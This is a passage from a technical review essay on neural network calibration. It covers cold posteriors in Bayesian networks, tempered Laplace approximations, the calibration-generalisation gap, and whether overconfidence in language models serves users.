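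Wenzel and colleagues had tried a similar change to their image network, with less decisive results. Without augmentation or batch normalisation, accuracy was 87.8% at about $T = 0.02$ and 87.1% at $T = 1$, and log loss was almost the same. Augmentation seems to explain most of the effect on photographs, but it can't have caused the original result on film reviews, because that experiment used none.

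The prior may also be at fault. Networks that Wenzel and colleagues drew from their prior tended to put almost every photograph in the same few classes, which is an implausible assumption to make before seeing any data. Changing the prior's width didn't remove the cold-posterior effect. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reports that any one of the three factors in its title can produce the effect. *Priors Matter* (2025) found that colder posteriors were also associated with better play in simple video games, and attributes this to misspecified priors as well.

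In the most recent study, *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) combined four families of priors with several low-compute approximations of the posterior, all without data augmentation. The results depended heavily on the approximation and hardly at all on the prior. Cooling helped most with mean-field methods, which treat every weight as independent of the others. According to earlier work they cite, such methods can overstate the variance of predictions, and cooling compensates for this.

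These explanations disagree about the cause, and *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) still described the effect as not completely explained. But label noise, augmentation and mean-field approximation would all leave the standard posterior too uncertain. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) takes a different approach and reaches a compatible result, that the effect occurs only when the standard posterior underfits. If these accounts are right, cooling corrects a miscalibration, much as truncation can undo the smoothing left by pretraining.

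### A case where accuracy and calibration conflict

*The Fine Print on Tempered Posteriors* (Pitas and Arbel, 2023) provides the strongest contrary evidence. It used the Laplace approximation, which trains a network normally and then places a bell-shaped distribution around the trained weights. Lowering the temperature narrows the distribution until only the original network remains. On four image datasets, the lowest temperature nearly always gave the highest accuracy. Some spread in the distribution improved calibration, but it reduced accuracy on every dataset except FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures.

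Pitas and Arbel also dispute that tempering merely corrects a wrong prior or likelihood. When they fitted the approximation around different trained networks, keeping the data and likelihood the same, the same temperature gave different accuracies. They argue instead that Bayes' rule does not guarantee the best accuracy on new data, so there is no reason to expect it at $T = 1$.

In this experiment, a sharper posterior was more accurate and less calibrated. This is the best support for the third premise as a claim about miscalibration, but one setting affected both confidence and accuracy. Spreading the weights lowers the network's confidence by randomly changing the trained weights, and those changes can also make its predictions worse. Raising the output temperature of the coldest network would lower its confidence without affecting its accuracy. The experiment therefore shows that adding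 uncertainty by spreading the weights lowers accuracy, but it doesn't show that accuracy requires overconfidence.

### Whether better calibration costs generalisation

Wong comes closest to the fourth premise. The paper proposes training models to mark unsupported sentences with a special token, then warns that measures against hallucination might also remove good generalisations. This concern is reasonable, but the paper includes no experiment to test it.

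In Huang and colleagues' comparison, training a single matrix removes the preference for shared patterns, and the model can no longer infer that Raul speaks French. A method that taught a model to ignore all unconfirmed patterns might do similar harm. Lowering the probability of "French" from 0.99 to 0.80 would not prevent this inference, because "French" would still be the model's top answer.

Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, offer evidence that calibration and generalisation usually go together. They start from an inequality that always holds:

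$$\text{ECE}_{\text{test}} \leq \text{ECE}_{\text{train}} + \bigl|\text{ECE}_{\text{test}} - \text{ECE}_{\text{train}}\bigr|$$

They then report two regularities in networks trained with log loss. Calibration error on the training data is close to zero, even early on when the network still makes many mistakes. And the gap in calibration is no larger than the ordinary generalisation gap:

$$\bigl|\text{ECE}_{\text{test}} - \text{ECE}_{\text{train}}\bigr| \leq \bigl|\text{error}_{\text{test}} - \text{error}_{\text{train}}\bigr|$$

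If a network gets 2% of its training examples wrong and 6% of new ones, its calibration error on new examples should be at most about 0.04, the difference between the two error rates. More data or a smaller model narrows that difference, so either should also improve calibration.

The experiments tested several network designs on synthetic photographs of cars and trucks, with a ten-class version as a check. Some networks trained repeatedly on the same 10,000 images and eventually memorised them. Such a network becomes almost certain of every prediction, so its calibration error on new images approaches its error rate. Networks that trained on fresh images throughout stayed well calibrated.

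The memorising network gives the fourth premise some support, because its calibration on new images began to worsen while its accuracy on them was still improving. Stopping training at the best-calibrated point would have meant lower accuracy. But the networks trained on fresh images had no such trade-off, which suggests that it came from training repeatedly on too little data. Base language models are trained on a large amount of varied text, so they may be closer to the networks trained on fresh images. That would fit their good calibration, though Carrell and colleagues didn't test language models.

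They observed their second regularity but did not prove it, and they say it isn't always true. *What You See is What You Get* (2022) proves a related result, but only for networks that satisfy a strong condition on how similarly they behave on training and new data.

Even where the bound holds, a small gap doesn't mean good performance, since a network that is wrong on 40% of both training and new examples has no gap at all. The bound also doesn't imply that improving calibration directly would improve accuracy, or even preserve it. It applies only to new examples of the same kind as the training data, and only when the objective is log loss. It therefore doesn't cover Huang and colleagues' test, which used facts that the training text had systematically left out, or reinforcement learning, which doesn't use log loss.

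The previous section gives more direct evidence about language models: several calibration-aware training methods removed much of the overconfidence with little or no loss of accuracy. The fourth premise is therefore false if "commitment" means excess confidence. It holds only for training that also removes a model's preference for the right pattern, and in that case the benefit came from the preference rather than the miscalibration.

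### Overconfidence as a convenience for users

Some overconfidence might also be useful in practice, whatever its effect on learning. Hu and colleagues raise this as an objection to their own position. In many applications, only the accuracy of a single answer matters, and users often prefer direct replies and can find hedging evasive or unhelpful.

Their four facets of miscalibration show how far this defence could reach:

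| Facet | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic | Samples don't follow a distribution that the prompt specifies | GPT-4o picks 7 more than 60% of the time as a "random" number from 1 to 10 |
| Semantic | Confidence doesn't match correctness | A model confidently miscounts the Rs in "strawberry" |
| Distributional | A few typical responses crowd out other valid ones | Stories about a group of people repeat the same clichés |
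| Metacognitive | The model misjudges its own competence | A model spends almost 1,000 tokens on 2 + 3 |

The defence applies mainly to the semantic facet, where a question has one right answer and the user wants it. Committing to one answer is a mistake when the user wants variety, as when a model asked for random numbers nearly always picks 7, or one asked for varied stories keeps writing the same one. A model that misjudges its competence can also waste effort or make mistakes, and neither helps the user.

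Hu and colleagues reply that the objection confuses a model's estimate of its own reliability with what it displays. Designers can hide the confidence signal and show one plain answer, but they still need that signal to track correctness so they can decide when a plain answer is safe and when the system should search for documents or ask a person to check.

The reply to the objection holds even if neither the model's wording nor its sampling frequencies are calibrated. The signal could come from a separate component that reads the model's activations, while the model keeps giving short, direct answers. Preferring such answers is therefore not a reason to want an overconfident signal.
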